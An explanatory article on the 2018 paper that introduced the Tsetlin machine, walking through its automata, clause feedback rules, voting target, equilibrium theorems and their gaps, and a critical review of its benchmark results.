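# The 2018 paper that introduced the Tsetlin machine

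## How simple automata learn logical rules

The Tsetlin machine is a machine-learning classifier that stores what it learns as logical rules instead of numerical weights. Ole-Christoffer Granmo, a professor at the University of Agder in Grimstad, Norway, introduced it in *The Tsetlin Machine* (2018) and compared it with neural networks and other standard methods. He posted the first version of the paper online on 4 April 2018 and revised it through version 15, dated 2 January 2021. Because the paper's claims changed between versions, the definitions, notation and probabilities below are those of version 15.

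The classifier learns from rows of o bits, X = (x₁, …, xₒ), each with a label y that is 0 or 1, and has to predict the labels of new rows. Labels may be noisy, so the best possible classifier gives each row its more probable label. Many methods can do this, but Granmo also wanted rules, such as "x₁ is true and x₂ is false", that a person can read and a computer can evaluate with bit operations.

A class may contain several distinct patterns, and the learner has to discover them without being told which pattern each example came from. This complication affects the whole design. The smallest case is XOR, where y is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Label 1 covers the rows (1,0) and (0,1). These rows have no input value in common, so no single rule of the form "this and that" can cover both and exclude the other rows.

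### Tsetlin's automaton

The learning component dates from 1961, when the Soviet mathematician Michael Tsetlin published a compact solution to what is now called the two-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action 1 earns a reward with probability p₁ and action 2 with probability p₂; otherwise, the learner receives a penalty. The learner does not know either probability, and both may change over time. The goal is to find the better action in as few attempts as possible.

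A Tsetlin automaton's only memory is a single integer from 1 to 2N, the number of its current state. It performs action 1 in states 1 to N and action 2 in states N+1 to 2N. A penalty moves it one state towards the middle, or into the other half if it is in state N or N+1. A reward moves it one state away from the middle, unless it is already in state 1 or 2N, where it stays.

With N = 3 there are six states. A short run, starting at the edge of action 1, looks like this:

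| Step | State | Action | Response | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | penalty | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | reward | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | reward | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | reward | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | penalty | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | penalty | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | penalty | 3 |

At the start, one penalty was enough to make the automaton switch from action 1 to action 2. After action 2 had earned its rewards, it took three penalties to make the automaton switch back. The extra states make it less likely to abandon a good action after a few unlucky penalties. Suppose action 1 earns a reward 80% of the time and action 2 only 40%. In the long run, the six-state automaton spends about 97% of its time on action 1, compared with 75% for a two-state automaton, which switches after every penalty.

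The rule works poorly when both actions earn penalties more often than rewards, because the automaton keeps falling back to the middle states. Adding states helps very little in this case. With reward probabilities of 40% and 20%, for example, the automaton chooses the better action at most 75% of the time, however many states it has. The abstract's statement that the automaton "learns the optimal action in stochastic environments" is therefore true only for some environments. This is less of a problem in the Tsetlin machine, because its designer chooses the rewards and penalties.

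Researchers had been building classifiers out of learning automata for four decades before 2018. According to Granmo, most of that work used more complicated automata that store a probability for each action and sample from it. He also describes it as limited to small problems and to classes that a linear boundary or a simple decision tree can separate. The Tsetlin machine returns to simpler automata that each store only an integer, and it gets its expressive power from logic.

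### Literals, clauses and votes

A literal is an input variable or its negation. A set of o inputs has 2o literals, x₁ to xₒ and ¬x₁ to ¬xₒ, where ¬x is 1 exactly when x is 0. A clause is a set of literals joined by AND (written ∧), and it outputs 1 only when all of them are 1. For example, the clause x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, regardless of the other inputs.

For o inputs, each clause has 2o Tsetlin automata, one per literal. Each automaton faces a two-armed bandit problem in which action 1, Exclude, leaves its literal out of the clause and action 2, Include, puts it in. With two inputs and six-state automata, for example, the clause contains x₁ if the automaton for x₁ is in state 4, but leaves out x₂ if the automaton for x₂ is in state 3. The states of the four automata determine the rule, so changing it only requires adding 1 to some integers and subtracting 1 from others.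 When a program stores these integers in binary, the leading bit of each gives the choice between Include and Exclude, so a computer can evaluate the clause with NOT, AND and a comparison.

Granmo illustrates the result with a clause learned from handwritten 1s on an 8-by-8 grid of pixels. Five pixels must be on, thirty must be off, and the remaining twenty-nine can take either value. The clause is hard to read as a conjunction of 35 literals, but it is fairly clear when laid out on the grid, and certainly clearer than the weights of a neural network, to which the paper compares it.

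A single clause covers a single pattern, so the machine uses many. The user sets their number, n. Half have positive polarity, meaning that they vote for y = 1, and half have negative polarity and vote for y = 0. Write C¹ⱼ for the positive clauses and C⁰ⱼ for the negative ones, with j running from 1 to n/2. The machine computes

v = Σⱼ C¹ⱼ(X) − Σⱼ C⁰ⱼ(X)

and outputs 1 if v ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A clause that outputs 0 casts no vote, and a tie counts as 1.

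Four clauses suffice for XOR:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ (positive) | ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ (positive) | x₁ ∧ x₂ (negative) | ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ (negative) | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Without the negative clauses, v would be 0 on (0,0) and (1,1), and the machine would output 1 for every input. With enough clauses, the machine can represent any of the 2^(2^o) possible functions from o bits to one bit, because any formula of propositional logic is equivalent to a set of clauses joined by OR. Whether it can find the right clauses depends on the feedback.

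### The two feedback tables

Training proceeds one example at a time. The machine reads off the current clauses from the states of the automata, evaluates them on the example, and then hands out rewards and penalties. A clause whose polarity matches the label may receive Type I feedback, which makes it match frequent examples of its own class. A clause of the opposite polarity may receive Type II feedback, which pushes it to stop matching. ("May", because a voting target T, compared with the current vote, sets the probability that a clause gets any feedback on a given example.)

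Within a clause, the response to each automaton depends on three things: the output of the whole clause, the value of the automaton's own literal, and the automaton's current action. Granmo adds a third response to Tsetlin's two. Besides reward and penalty there is inaction, which leaves the state as it is. These are the probabilities for Type I feedback:

| Current action | Response | Clause 1, literal 1 | Clause 1, literal 0 | Clause 0, literal 1 | Clause 0, literal 0 |
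|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include | Reward | (s−1)/s | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Include | Inaction | 1/s | n/a | (s−1)/s | (s−1)/s |
| Include | Penalty | 0 | n/a | 1/s | 1/s |
| Exclude | Reward | 0 | 1/s | 1/s | 1/s |
| Exclude | Inaction | 1/s | (s−1)/s | (s−1)/s | (s−1)/s |
| Exclude | Penalty | (s−1)/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number s, which the user sets to 1 or more, is the specificity. It decides how rare a pattern a clause may capture.

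When the clause outputs 1 and the literal is also 1, the clause has correctly matched an example of its class and the literal is true of that example. The feedback therefore favours Include. With the large probability (s−1)/s, it rewards an automaton that already includes the literal and penalises one that excludes it. This makes the clause longer and more specific.

When the clause outputs 1 but the literal is 0, the clause cannot contain the literal, because a false literal would have made the output 0. This is why the table has "n/a" for Include. Adding the literal would stop the clause from correctly matching the input, so the automaton receives a reward for Exclude, though only with the small probability 1/s.

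When the clause outputs 0, it has missed an example it ought to match. Shorter clauses match more examples, so the table penalises Include and rewards Exclude, again with probability 1/s. This probability doesn't depend on the literal's value, so an included literal that was true, and so didn't cause the miss, is as likely to draw a penalty as one that did.

The whole table is simpler to read as changes in the automaton's state number. A penalty for Exclude and a reward for Include both raise the number by 1, while a reward for Exclude and a penalty for Include both lower it by 1. (At the outermost states, a reward has no effect.) Type I feedback therefore raises the number with probability (s−1)/s when clause and literal are both 1, and lowers it with probability 1/s in every other case. The direction of the change does not depend on the automaton's current action, so Type I feedback avoids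 the problem that arises in the bandit setting when both actions earn mostly penalties.

The parameter s sets the threshold for keeping a literal in a clause. The pushes toward including and excluding the literal balance when clause and literal are both 1 on exactly a fraction 1/s of the examples that trigger Type I feedback. The literal tends to stay in the clause above that fraction and drop out below it. With s = 3.9, the threshold is about 26%. In noise-free XOR with equally frequent inputs, the clause x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ matches half of the label-1 examples, so its literals tend to stay. Adding an irrelevant random bit as a third literal would cut the match to 25%, just below the threshold. The paper's equilibrium proof relies on the balance at 1/s.

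Type I feedback alone would produce clauses that describe frequent patterns without any regard to the other class. Type II feedback supplies the missing part, and its table is nearly empty:

| Current action | Response | Clause 1, literal 1 | Clause 1, literal 0 | Clause 0, literal 1 | Clause 0, literal 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include | Reward | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Include | Inaction | 1 | n/a | 1 | 1 |
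| Include | Penalty | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Exclude | Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclude | Inaction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclude | Penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only entry that changes anything is the penalty for excluding a false literal from a clause that outputs 1. Such a clause is voting for the wrong class. Because it is a conjunction, including any literal that is false on this example would turn its output to 0, so the automata for all the false literals move towards Include with probability 1. Including a true literal would not change the output, so the automata for true literals get inaction. If the clause already outputs 0, there is no error to correct and every automaton gets inaction. The table never rewards Include, because Granmo leaves that to Type I feedback to avoid local minima.

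Granmo's textbook *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines* (2022) renames the paper's Type I and Type II feedback as Recognize, Erase and Reject feedback, on the grounds that the new names are easier to remember. It also describes the states as positions in a graded memory, from "Maximally Forgotten" to "Maximally Memorized".

Version 15 allows one optional change to the Type I table, called boosting of true positive feedback. In the column where clause and literal are both 1, (s−1)/s becomes 1 and 1/s becomes 0, so every correct match strengthens Include. Granmo reports that this improves accuracy on some real-life datasets. Boosting also lowers the break-even point from 1/s to 1/(s+1), or from 26% to about 20% when s = 3.9, so a boosted machine tolerates somewhat rarer patterns than its value of s suggests. The derivations behind the table use the unboosted probabilities.

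### One update, step by step

Take the XOR problem again, with s = 3.9, and a positive clause that so far contains only x₁. It matches (1,0), correctly, and (1,1), wrongly. The clause it should become is x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. Suppose that both of these examples bring feedback:

| Literal | Current action | Input (1,0), label 1: Type I | Input (1,1), label 0: Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Include | reward, probability 0.74 | inaction |
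| x₂ | Exclude | reward, probability 0.26 | inaction |
| ¬x₁ | Exclude | reward, probability 0.26 | penalty, certain |
| ¬x₂ | Exclude | penalty, probability 0.74 | penalty, certain |

On input (1,0), the clause outputs 1, and the literal ¬x₂, which the clause does not yet include, is also 1. With probability 2.9/3.9 ≈ 0.74, the automaton for ¬x₂ receives a penalty and moves one state closer to Include. If it was in state N, the Exclude state next to Include, this penalty adds ¬x₂ and completes the clause.

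On (1,1), the clause outputs 1 although the label is 0. Two literals are false on that row, ¬x₁ and ¬x₂, and Type II feedback penalises the exclusion of both. Only ¬x₂ is a sensible addition, but Type II feedback treats them the same because either would make the clause output 0 on this row. If both automata were in state N, both now switch to including their literals, and the clause becomes x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. This is a contradiction, so the clause outputs 0 on every input and no longer contributes to any vote.

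This sort of accident is plausible early in training, because the algorithm starts every automaton in state N, one penalty away from Include. But Type II feedback does nothing to a clause that always outputs 0, so nothing pushes further literals into it. Type I feedback treats each label-1 example as a miss, and each round of it gives every included literal a 1/3.9 ≈ 0.26 chance of a penalty. The automata for ¬x₁ and ¬x₂ have only just crossed into state N+1, so a single penalty moves either one back to Exclude, which takes about four rounds of Type I feedback on average. If earlier rewards have moved the automaton for x₁ deeper into its Include half, x₁ will probably stay in the clause longer than ¬x₁ and ¬x₂.

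The result depends on which literal leaves first. About 43% of the time, ¬x₁ leaves alone, which gives the correct clause, x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. Just as often, ¬x₂ leaves alone, and the resulting clause, x₁ ∧ ¬x₁, is still a contradiction, so it continues to lose literals. Otherwise both leave in the same round, the clause returns to x₁, and learning resumes from there. The average wait for a penalty is s rounds, so the repair is slower when s is large. Losing a literal takes about four rounds here, but would take about forty with s = 40.

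When the automata start further from the edge, the contradiction is less likely to form. Suppose all four inputs are equally frequent, every example brings feedback and the clause is still x₁ alone. Over four examples, one of each input, the state number of ¬x₂ rises by 1.49 on average and that of ¬x₁ by 0.49. Type II feedback on (1,1) raises both equally, but Type I feedback also raises ¬x₂ on (1,0) and never raises ¬x₁. So ¬x₂ is usually included first, and the clause then outputs 0 on (1,1), which stops Type II feedback from raising ¬x₁ further.

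The finished clause x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ is stable because its two literals receive rewards more often than penalties. On (1,0), they receive rewards with probability 0.74. On (0,1), the other label-1 row, the clause outputs 0 and they receive penalties with probability 0.26. Both rows also reward the exclusion of x₂ and ¬x₁. The label-0 rows change nothing because the clause outputs 0 on them.

The row (0,1) still needs its own clause, but neither table provides for one. The tables alone would allow every positive clause to settle on x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, leaving half of the label-1 examples without a vote. The voting target T is meant to prevent this.

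## How the clauses are coordinated, and what the paper proves

The feedback in the two tables does not depend on what the other clauses do. For several positive clauses to divide the rows (1,0) and (0,1) between them, each automaton must receive some information about the whole machine. Earlier attempts to coordinate large teams of Tsetlin automata ran into what Granmo calls the vanishing signal-to-noise ratio problem.

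### One reward for many automata

The Goore Game, which Tsetlin also devised, is a simple example of the difficulty. In each round, every player votes yes or no. A referee counts the yes votes, then rewards or penalises each player at random. The probability of a reward depends only on the count and is highest at one particular count. The players can see neither the count nor each other, so each must learn from its own rewards whether its vote helped.

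This gets harder as the team grows. A player that switches from no to yes raises the count by 1. Meanwhile the other W players, if each independently votes yes with probability p, make the count fluctuate with a variance of W·p(1−p). Squaring the player's effect and dividing by this variance gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

1 / (W·p(1−p)).

At p = 0.5 the ratio is 0.4 with ten other players and 0.004 with a thousand, so a player in the larger team needs about a hundred times as many rounds to detect the effect of its own vote. This is the best case, because the referee's rewards are also random and add more noise.

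Extra states let an automaton average over more responses. Kleinrock and Tung explored the problem in 1996. According to Granmo, it ultimately requires an infinite number of states per automaton, which makes learning impractically slow. He says this problem has confined Tsetlin automata to small pattern-recognition tasks.

Even a modest Tsetlin machine has many automata. The one that Granmo trained on a noisy version of XOR has 20 clauses and 12 inputs, which makes 20 × 24 = 480 automata. If they all learned from a single Goore-style reward, the ratio would be about 0.008. A designer also couldn't write out a payoff for every situation by hand, because W automata with two actions each need W·2^W reward probabilities. That is 64 for the four automata of one XOR clause and more than 10^147 for 480 automata.

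Granmo addresses this by making most of the feedback local. Given the example's label, the direction in which an automaton moves depends only on its own clause and literal. The rest of the machine affects it through a single number, the vote v, which changes how often feedback arrives but never its direction. Granmo writes that this design eliminates the vanishing-ratio problem, but his theorems concern equilibria, and none gives a signal-to-noise ratio for the new game. The support for his claim comes from his experiments, in which machines with thousands of automata learned successfully.

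### The voting target

The user chooses a voting target T. On an example with label 1, the machine computes v, clips it to the range from −T to T, and gives each clause feedback with probability

(T − v) / 2T.

On an example with label 0, the probability is (T + v)/2T. The machine makes a separate random draw for each clause. With T = 15, the probabilities are:

| Vote v | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
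| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

Once the vote for a label-1 example reaches 15, that example no longer changes any clause. The remaining feedback comes from examples with weaker votes and can pull clauses towards patterns that still lack clauses. Granmo adapted the idea from an automaton-based method for the fractional knapsack problem, the problem of dividing a limited capacity among competing items. A single vote of the right polarity is enough for a correct output, but a wider margin helps when the data are noisy.

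Noise-free XOR shows how strong the pull is. Suppose that T = 15, s = 3.9, and all ten positive clauses have settled on x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. The vote is 10 on (1,0) and 0 on (0,1), so the two rows trigger Type I feedback with probabilities 1/6 and 1/2. The clauses match only the first row, which supplies 25% of this feedback, just below the 26% needed to keep a literal in a clause at s = 3.9. The clauses therefore slowly lose their literals.

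If one clause then settles on ¬x₁ ∧ x₂, the votes become 9 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.47. The row (1,0) now supplies 30% of the Type I feedback, which is enough to keep the other nine clauses as they are. Both rows get the right output. With these settings, the target keeps a pattern from going without a clause, but it doesn't make the clauses divide evenly.

These settings are close to those of Granmo's noisy XOR benchmark, which also has 20 clauses and T = 15. The benchmark machine has ten positive clauses, so v cannot exceed 10 and never reaches the target. The feedback probability on a label-1 example therefore cannot fall below 1/6. If the ten clauses split evenly between the two rows, v is 5 and the probability is 1/3. Granmo notes that a machine with too few clauses to reach T still learns robustly, because feedback becomes gradually more likely the further the vote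 is from T. In this benchmark, the target still balances the clauses between patterns, although feedback never stops completely.

### Payoffs for a single clause

Granmo treats this process as a game, with every automaton as a player, to find out where it can settle. An action's payoff is its probability of reward minus its probability of penalty. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

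The analysis covers problems that clauses can solve exactly. Each class consists of sub-patterns, and each sub-pattern has a correct clause that matches no input of the other class. This clause matches more than 1/s of the inputs in its own class, and adding any other literal would reduce that share below 1/s.

This is a real restriction because one value of s has to suit every sub-pattern. Suppose one sub-pattern makes up 60% of a class and another 20%. Keeping the rarer one requires s above 5. The clause for the common one could then include a literal for an irrelevant random bit and still cover 30% of the class, which is above the threshold. The machine could classify correctly with such clauses, but it would need more of them.

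Without noise, the payoffs are short formulas. Let q be the share of the class that a clause covers when it contains a given literal. With the Type I probabilities, each example of the class gives Include an average payoff of

q·(s−1)/s − (1−q)/s = q − 1/s.

The payoff for Exclude is 1/s − q, minus a further amount from Type II feedback if leaving the literal out lets the clause match inputs of the other class. For x₁ in the clause x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, q is 0.5, so at s = 3.9 the payoff is about 0.24 for Include and at most −0.24 for Exclude.

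An ordinary Nash equilibrium only requires each player to have chosen the better of its two actions. Granmo also requires the chosen action to have a positive payoff, because a Tsetlin automaton drifts back to its middle states when both actions receive more penalties than rewards.

The contradiction x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ shows why the extra condition matters. In two-input XOR with s = 10, this clause always outputs 0, so including x₁ has a payoff of −0.1. If only the x₁ automaton switched to Exclude, the clause would become ¬x₁ and wrongly match (0,0), where Type II feedback is certain to penalise the exclusion. The payoff would then be 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The same holds for the ¬x₁ automaton, and those for x₂ and ¬x₂ would also lose by switching, so the useless clause is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. But the automata that include x₁ and ¬x₁ receive only penalties, so they soon switch to Exclude. Granmo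 gives this behaviour as one reason why another bandit algorithm could not simply replace the Tsetlin automaton.

Theorem 1 applies to a single clause without noise. It states that the correct clauses are the only equilibria in which every automaton has a positive payoff. To prove this, Granmo rules out clauses with too many literals, clauses with too few, and clauses that match inputs of the other class. He uses the formula q − 1/s to rule out the first two. If a clause covers less than 1/s of its class, its included literals have negative payoffs. If it could include another literal and still cover more than 1/s, excluding that literal has a negative payoff.

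The argument about clauses that match the other class is weaker. In version 14, from December 2020, Granmo assumes that the Type I rewards and penalties for a missing literal roughly cancel, because otherwise the clause would already have failed for having too many or too few literals. This overlooks the case where adding the literal would take the clause well below 1/s. Type I feedback then pushes to exclude the literal and can outweigh the push from Type II feedback to include it.

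A small example has exactly this property. Take XOR with equally frequent labels, s = 2.5, and a third input r that is 1 on half of the label-1 examples and on 20% of the label-0 examples, whatever x₁ and x₂ are. The correct clause x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ covers 50% of its class, which is above the threshold of 40%. Adding r would reduce this to 25%, and the clause matches no label-0 input, so the problem meets the conditions above. Now suppose that the clause contains only r. The table gives the average change in each automaton's state number over one label-1 and one label-0 example, where a positive number is a move towards Include:

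| Literal | Current action | From label 1 | From label 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | Include | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| ¬r | Exclude | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| x₁, x₂, ¬x₁ or ¬x₂ | Exclude | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

Every automaton moves deeper into its current action. The clause r is therefore an equilibrium with positive payoffs, although it wrongly matches a fifth of the other class. Learning can reach this equilibrium from an empty clause, because r then receives the strongest push towards Include. At s = 3.5 the total for x₁ becomes +0.06, and the clause r is no longer an equilibrium. So the conclusion of Theorem 1 does not follow from these conditions for every permitted s, though a better choice of s can make it hold.

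### Flipped labels and the range of s

Granmo next considers static noise, in which every label has the same probability of being wrong. He compensates by multiplying s by a factor large enough to keep the right literals in and small enough to keep the wrong ones out. For XOR with 40% of the labels flipped, his lemma gives a narrow range of s, from about 3.33 to 4, in which a single correct clause is stable.

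Noise raises the lower limit on s. Without it, half of the label-1 examples come from the row (1,0), but that share falls to 30% when 40% of the label-1 examples are mislabelled (0,0) or (1,1) rows. The literals of x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ stay in only if 1/s is below 0.30, so s must exceed 3.33.

The upper limit on s is needed to keep out irrelevant inputs, of which the benchmark has ten. With a random bit added, the clause would match 15% of the label-1 examples, so Type I feedback alone would keep the bit out for any s up to 6.67. But 40% of the examples on (1,0) now have the label 0. When the clause matches one of these, Type II feedback pushes every false literal, random bits among them, towards Include, as it would after a real error. This lowers the limit to 4.

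At other noise rates the upper limit remains 4, while the lower limit is 2 divided by the proportion of correct labels. The range is 2 to 4 without noise and 2.5 to 4 with 20% of labels flipped. The two limits meet only at 50%, when the labels contain no information.

Granmo used s = 3.9 in the experiment, which is inside the range. He chose it from a plot of mean accuracy over 100 runs for each value of s, in which accuracy rose with s and then gradually declined. The agreement is encouraging, but the margin is small. At 3.9, excluding a random bit earns a reward on 10.9% of examples and a penalty on 10.6%, so the automata for random bits will sometimes move into Include. There they receive about twice as many penalties as rewards, which soon sends them back.

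### Many clauses at once

All of this concerns one clause that receives feedback at a constant rate. Theorem 3 of version 14 adds the voting target, T. According to the theorem, if there is no noise and the machine has exactly T clauses for each sub-pattern, the only equilibrium has T copies of each correct clause. If more than T clauses shared one sub-pattern, another would have fewer than T. The first would produce no feedback, while the second would still produce Type I feedback and draw clauses away from the first. When every sub-pattern has T clauses, all feedback stops, so the payoffs are zero instead of positive and the machine stops changing.

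The proof compares ways of dividing up correct clauses and depends on having enough of them. In the XOR example above, where ten positive clauses cannot reach a target of 15, a nine-to-one split is also stable.

For noisy labels, Granmo states that the proof has the same structure and omits it for brevity. His feedback probabilities contradict this. When v = T on an input whose true label is 1, the probability of feedback is 0 if the given label is correct and 1 if it is flipped. The only Type I feedback that then reaches a literal in a correct positive clause comes from inputs of the other class mislabelled as 1. The clause outputs 0 on those inputs, so this feedback can only penalize including the literal. T copies of each correct clause are therefore not an equilibrium when labels are noisy, however many clauses the machine has.

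With 40% of labels flipped, the vote settles below the target T, because correct and flipped labels produce equal amounts of feedback at v = T/5, which is 3 votes when T = 15. Ten clauses per side can supply that margin, so the benchmark's target of 15 is less odd than it looks, even though it seems unreachable. The votes also narrow the range of s, because each additional vote for the right answer reduces the feedback from correct labels and increases the feedback from flipped ones. If all four XOR rows have the same margin, correct clauses are stable at s = 3.9 with a margin of two votes but start to lose literals at three. Two votes are enough for the right output, but nothing makes the machine as a whole settle into a final set of clauses.

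### From equilibria to convergence

In the abstract of version 15, Granmo writes that the equilibrium result "translates to learning without local optima, only global ones". This claim is stronger than the theorems support. The proofs have gaps, and proving that an equilibrium exists, where learning can stop, doesn't prove that the automata will reach it.

Granmo made a stronger claim in the abstract of version 1, arguing that the machine finds the formula with optimal accuracy "with probability arbitrarily close to unity". The abstract of version 15 omits this sentence. In version 14, Granmo ends the theoretical section more cautiously, remarking that teams of learning automata tend to converge in games of this kind. The convergence proofs he mentions there are for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for games in which all players receive identical payoffs. The Tsetlin machine's game is neither,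 since a single example can reward one automaton and penalise another.

Granmo and his colleagues at Agder then studied convergence separately, starting with very small cases. In *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the IDENTITY- and NOT Operators* (2020), Zhang, Jiao and colleagues analysed the two functions in which the label copies or inverts a single input. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator* followed on 8 January 2021, six days after version 15. In it, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, including Granmo, showed that a machine with just two clauses can converge almost surely to XOR, which means with probability 1 if training continues indefinitely. They acknowledged in the abstract that many of the machine's properties still lacked a mathematical analysis.

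This is a stronger kind of result than the equilibrium theorems because it follows the learning process itself, but it is also much narrower. It covers two clauses over two inputs, which contain eight automata, compared with 480 in the noisy XOR benchmark.

In the second chapter of the 2022 textbook, Granmo again builds up from small cases and treats learning as a random process. With two literals, each automaton's feedback depends on the other's choice. He explains this through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players both end up worse off when each chooses what is best for themselves. The chapter then adds a second rule, and the interaction between literals makes the rules interact too.

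## What the five benchmarks show

No theorem covers machines with hundreds or thousands of clauses, so the evidence that they learn well comes from experiments. Version 1 of the paper has four benchmarks: iris flowers, small handwritten digits, a board game and noisy XOR. Later versions add MNIST, a much larger collection of handwritten digits. The figures below come from version 15, except where an earlier version matters.

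Several of these problems have more than two classes, so Granmo uses a Multi-Class Tsetlin machine, which gives each class its own positive and negative clauses and picks the class with the highest vote. Each training example trains the clauses of the correct class as if the label were 1, and those of one other class, chosen at random, as if it were 0. He also uses this design for noisy XOR, where the 20 clauses form two sets of ten. Each class has only five positive clauses, so its vote cannot exceed 5, well short of the target of 15.

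These are the settings for four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Input bits | Share used for training | Runs | Clauses | s | T | States per automaton | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Iris | 16 | 80% | 1,000 | 300 | 3.0 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Binary Digits | 192 | 80% | 100 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 10 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Noisy XOR | 12 | 50% | 100 | 20 | 3.9 | 15 | 100 | 200 |
| MNIST | 784 | 60,000 of 70,000 | 50 | 40,000 | 10.0 | 50 | 256 | 400 |

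Granmo reports accuracy after the last epoch (one pass through the training data), although earlier epochs often did better, because choosing the best one by its test score would overstate the machine's accuracy. This is good practice. The tuning of the rival methods is less reassuring, because he describes it as "relatively light" grid searches, which try a limited set of combinations of settings.

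### Flowers and small digits

The Iris dataset has 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements each. Granmo turned each measurement into four bits and joined the bits into a row of 16. The digits dataset has 64 pixels per image, at three bits per pixel. In both cases he removed the boundaries between the numbers to make the task harder, so a learner also has to discover which bits belong together.

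The mean test accuracies, in percent, are below, with noisy XOR included for later. The network is a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network.

| Method | Binary Iris | Binary Digits | Noisy XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | 95.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Neural network | 93.8 | 93.5 | 95.4 |
| Logistic regression | 92.6 | 94.0 | 49.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 91.6 | 91.3 | 49.8 |
| Support vector machine | 93.6 | 50.5 | 58.0 |

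The Tsetlin machine has the highest mean in every column. Its lead on Iris is small: averaged over the 1,000 random splits, it beats the network by 1.2 points, or about two of the 150 flowers. Because every split reuses the same flowers, the 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 reflects random variation in the splits and training, but not how results might differ with newly collected flowers.

The encoding also affects the comparison, because a Tsetlin machine needs bits, while the other methods were designed for numbers and would normally get the measurements themselves. If the bits are ordinary binary digits, as Granmo's description suggests, a pixel that brightens from 3 to 4 goes from 011 to 100 and changes all three bits, while going from 0 to 4 changes only one. Methods that compare examples by distance therefore treat similar pixel values as very different. Logistic regression is less affected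 because it adds up weighted inputs and can recover the original number with weights of 4, 2 and 1. Since the results only show which method did best on these bits, they don't show which one a person with flower measurements should use.

On the digits, the support vector machine scored 100% on the training data and 50.5% on the test data, with individual runs between 25.8% and 77.8%. Granmo correctly treats such a drop as a sign of overfitting, but a drop this large points more to bad settings than to a weakness of the method.

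A common type of support vector machine measures the similarity of two examples as exp(−γd), where d is their squared distance and γ is a setting. For rows of bits, d is the number of bits that differ. If two images of the same digit differ in 40 of their 192 bits, their similarity is 0.81 with γ = 1/192 but about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ with γ = 1. With γ = 1, every training image resembles only itself, so the classifier can memorise the training set and learn almost nothing about new images. Whatever the exact cause here, testing the settings on held-out data would have exposed the problem. The encoding alone can't explain the result, since logistic regression reached 94.0% on the same bits and a linear support vector machine would probably have come close, so this row is best ignored.

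The paper's description of the digits data is also inconsistent. Granmo names the Pen-Based Recognition of Handwritten Digits dataset, with 10,992 examples, but then refers to its 64 features as pixels. That dataset has 16 features, which record pen positions. Images with 64 pixels belong to a different collection, and the software library scikit-learn includes 1,797 of them.

The scores fit the smaller set of 1,797 images. A fifth of that, rounded up, is 360, and the lowest and highest test scores of all five methods are multiples of 1/360 to the precision given. If the test set had held about 2,200 images, a fifth of 10,992, the odds of all ten scores matching this way would be roughly 1 in 27,000. So the machine was almost certainly trained on about 1,440 images instead of 8,800. Its lead over logistic regression, the next-best method, is then about six images per test set. Over 100 runs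 that is still a real lead, but on a much smaller problem than the one described.

### The board game

Granmo built the third dataset from *Axis & Allies*, a war game in which dice decide the battles. The dataset has 10,000 positions from a two-round mini-game. Player 1 holds one territory, Caucasus, and player 2 holds two, Ukraine and West Russia. Each player starts with a random number of tanks, up to 10, and infantry, up to 20. Player 2's forces are split randomly between the two territories. Player 1 attacks and has to capture both, then player 2 counterattacks and wins by taking Caucasus. The learner is given the starting forces and has to predict player 1's optimal attack.

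On this benchmark, the Tsetlin machine scored 87.7% and the network 87.6%, a difference of one position in a thousand. Each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.3 points even if all 10,000 positions had been available for testing, so the result is a tie.

The paper describes the repeated runs as using "100 different partitions" of the data, but three of the rival methods each have the same lowest and highest accuracy across all the runs. Different test sets would have moved those scores by at least a few tenths of a point. Every run probably used the same partition, and only the random numbers in training changed. Methods without randomness would then give the same result each time, and the reported spread would not measure how much the results depend on the choice of test positions.

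### Noisy XOR and small training sets

Noisy XOR has ten irrelevant inputs, and 40% of its training labels are flipped. The test labels are not flipped, so a learner that finds the rule can score 100%. Logistic regression and naive Bayes can't represent XOR, so they score at about chance level. The support vector machine does little better, though Granmo reports that it improves a lot with fewer irrelevant inputs.

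The network finds the pattern, but it averages 95.4% accuracy against 99.3% for the Tsetlin machine. This is the machine's clearest win over a method that can solve the problem. It is also the benchmark that suits the machine best, because the correct answer is a handful of two-literal clauses and Granmo had tuned s on this task. It is unknown how much of the 3.9-point lead a better regularised network would have closed. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting every training label, which matters a great deal when 40% of those labels are wrong.

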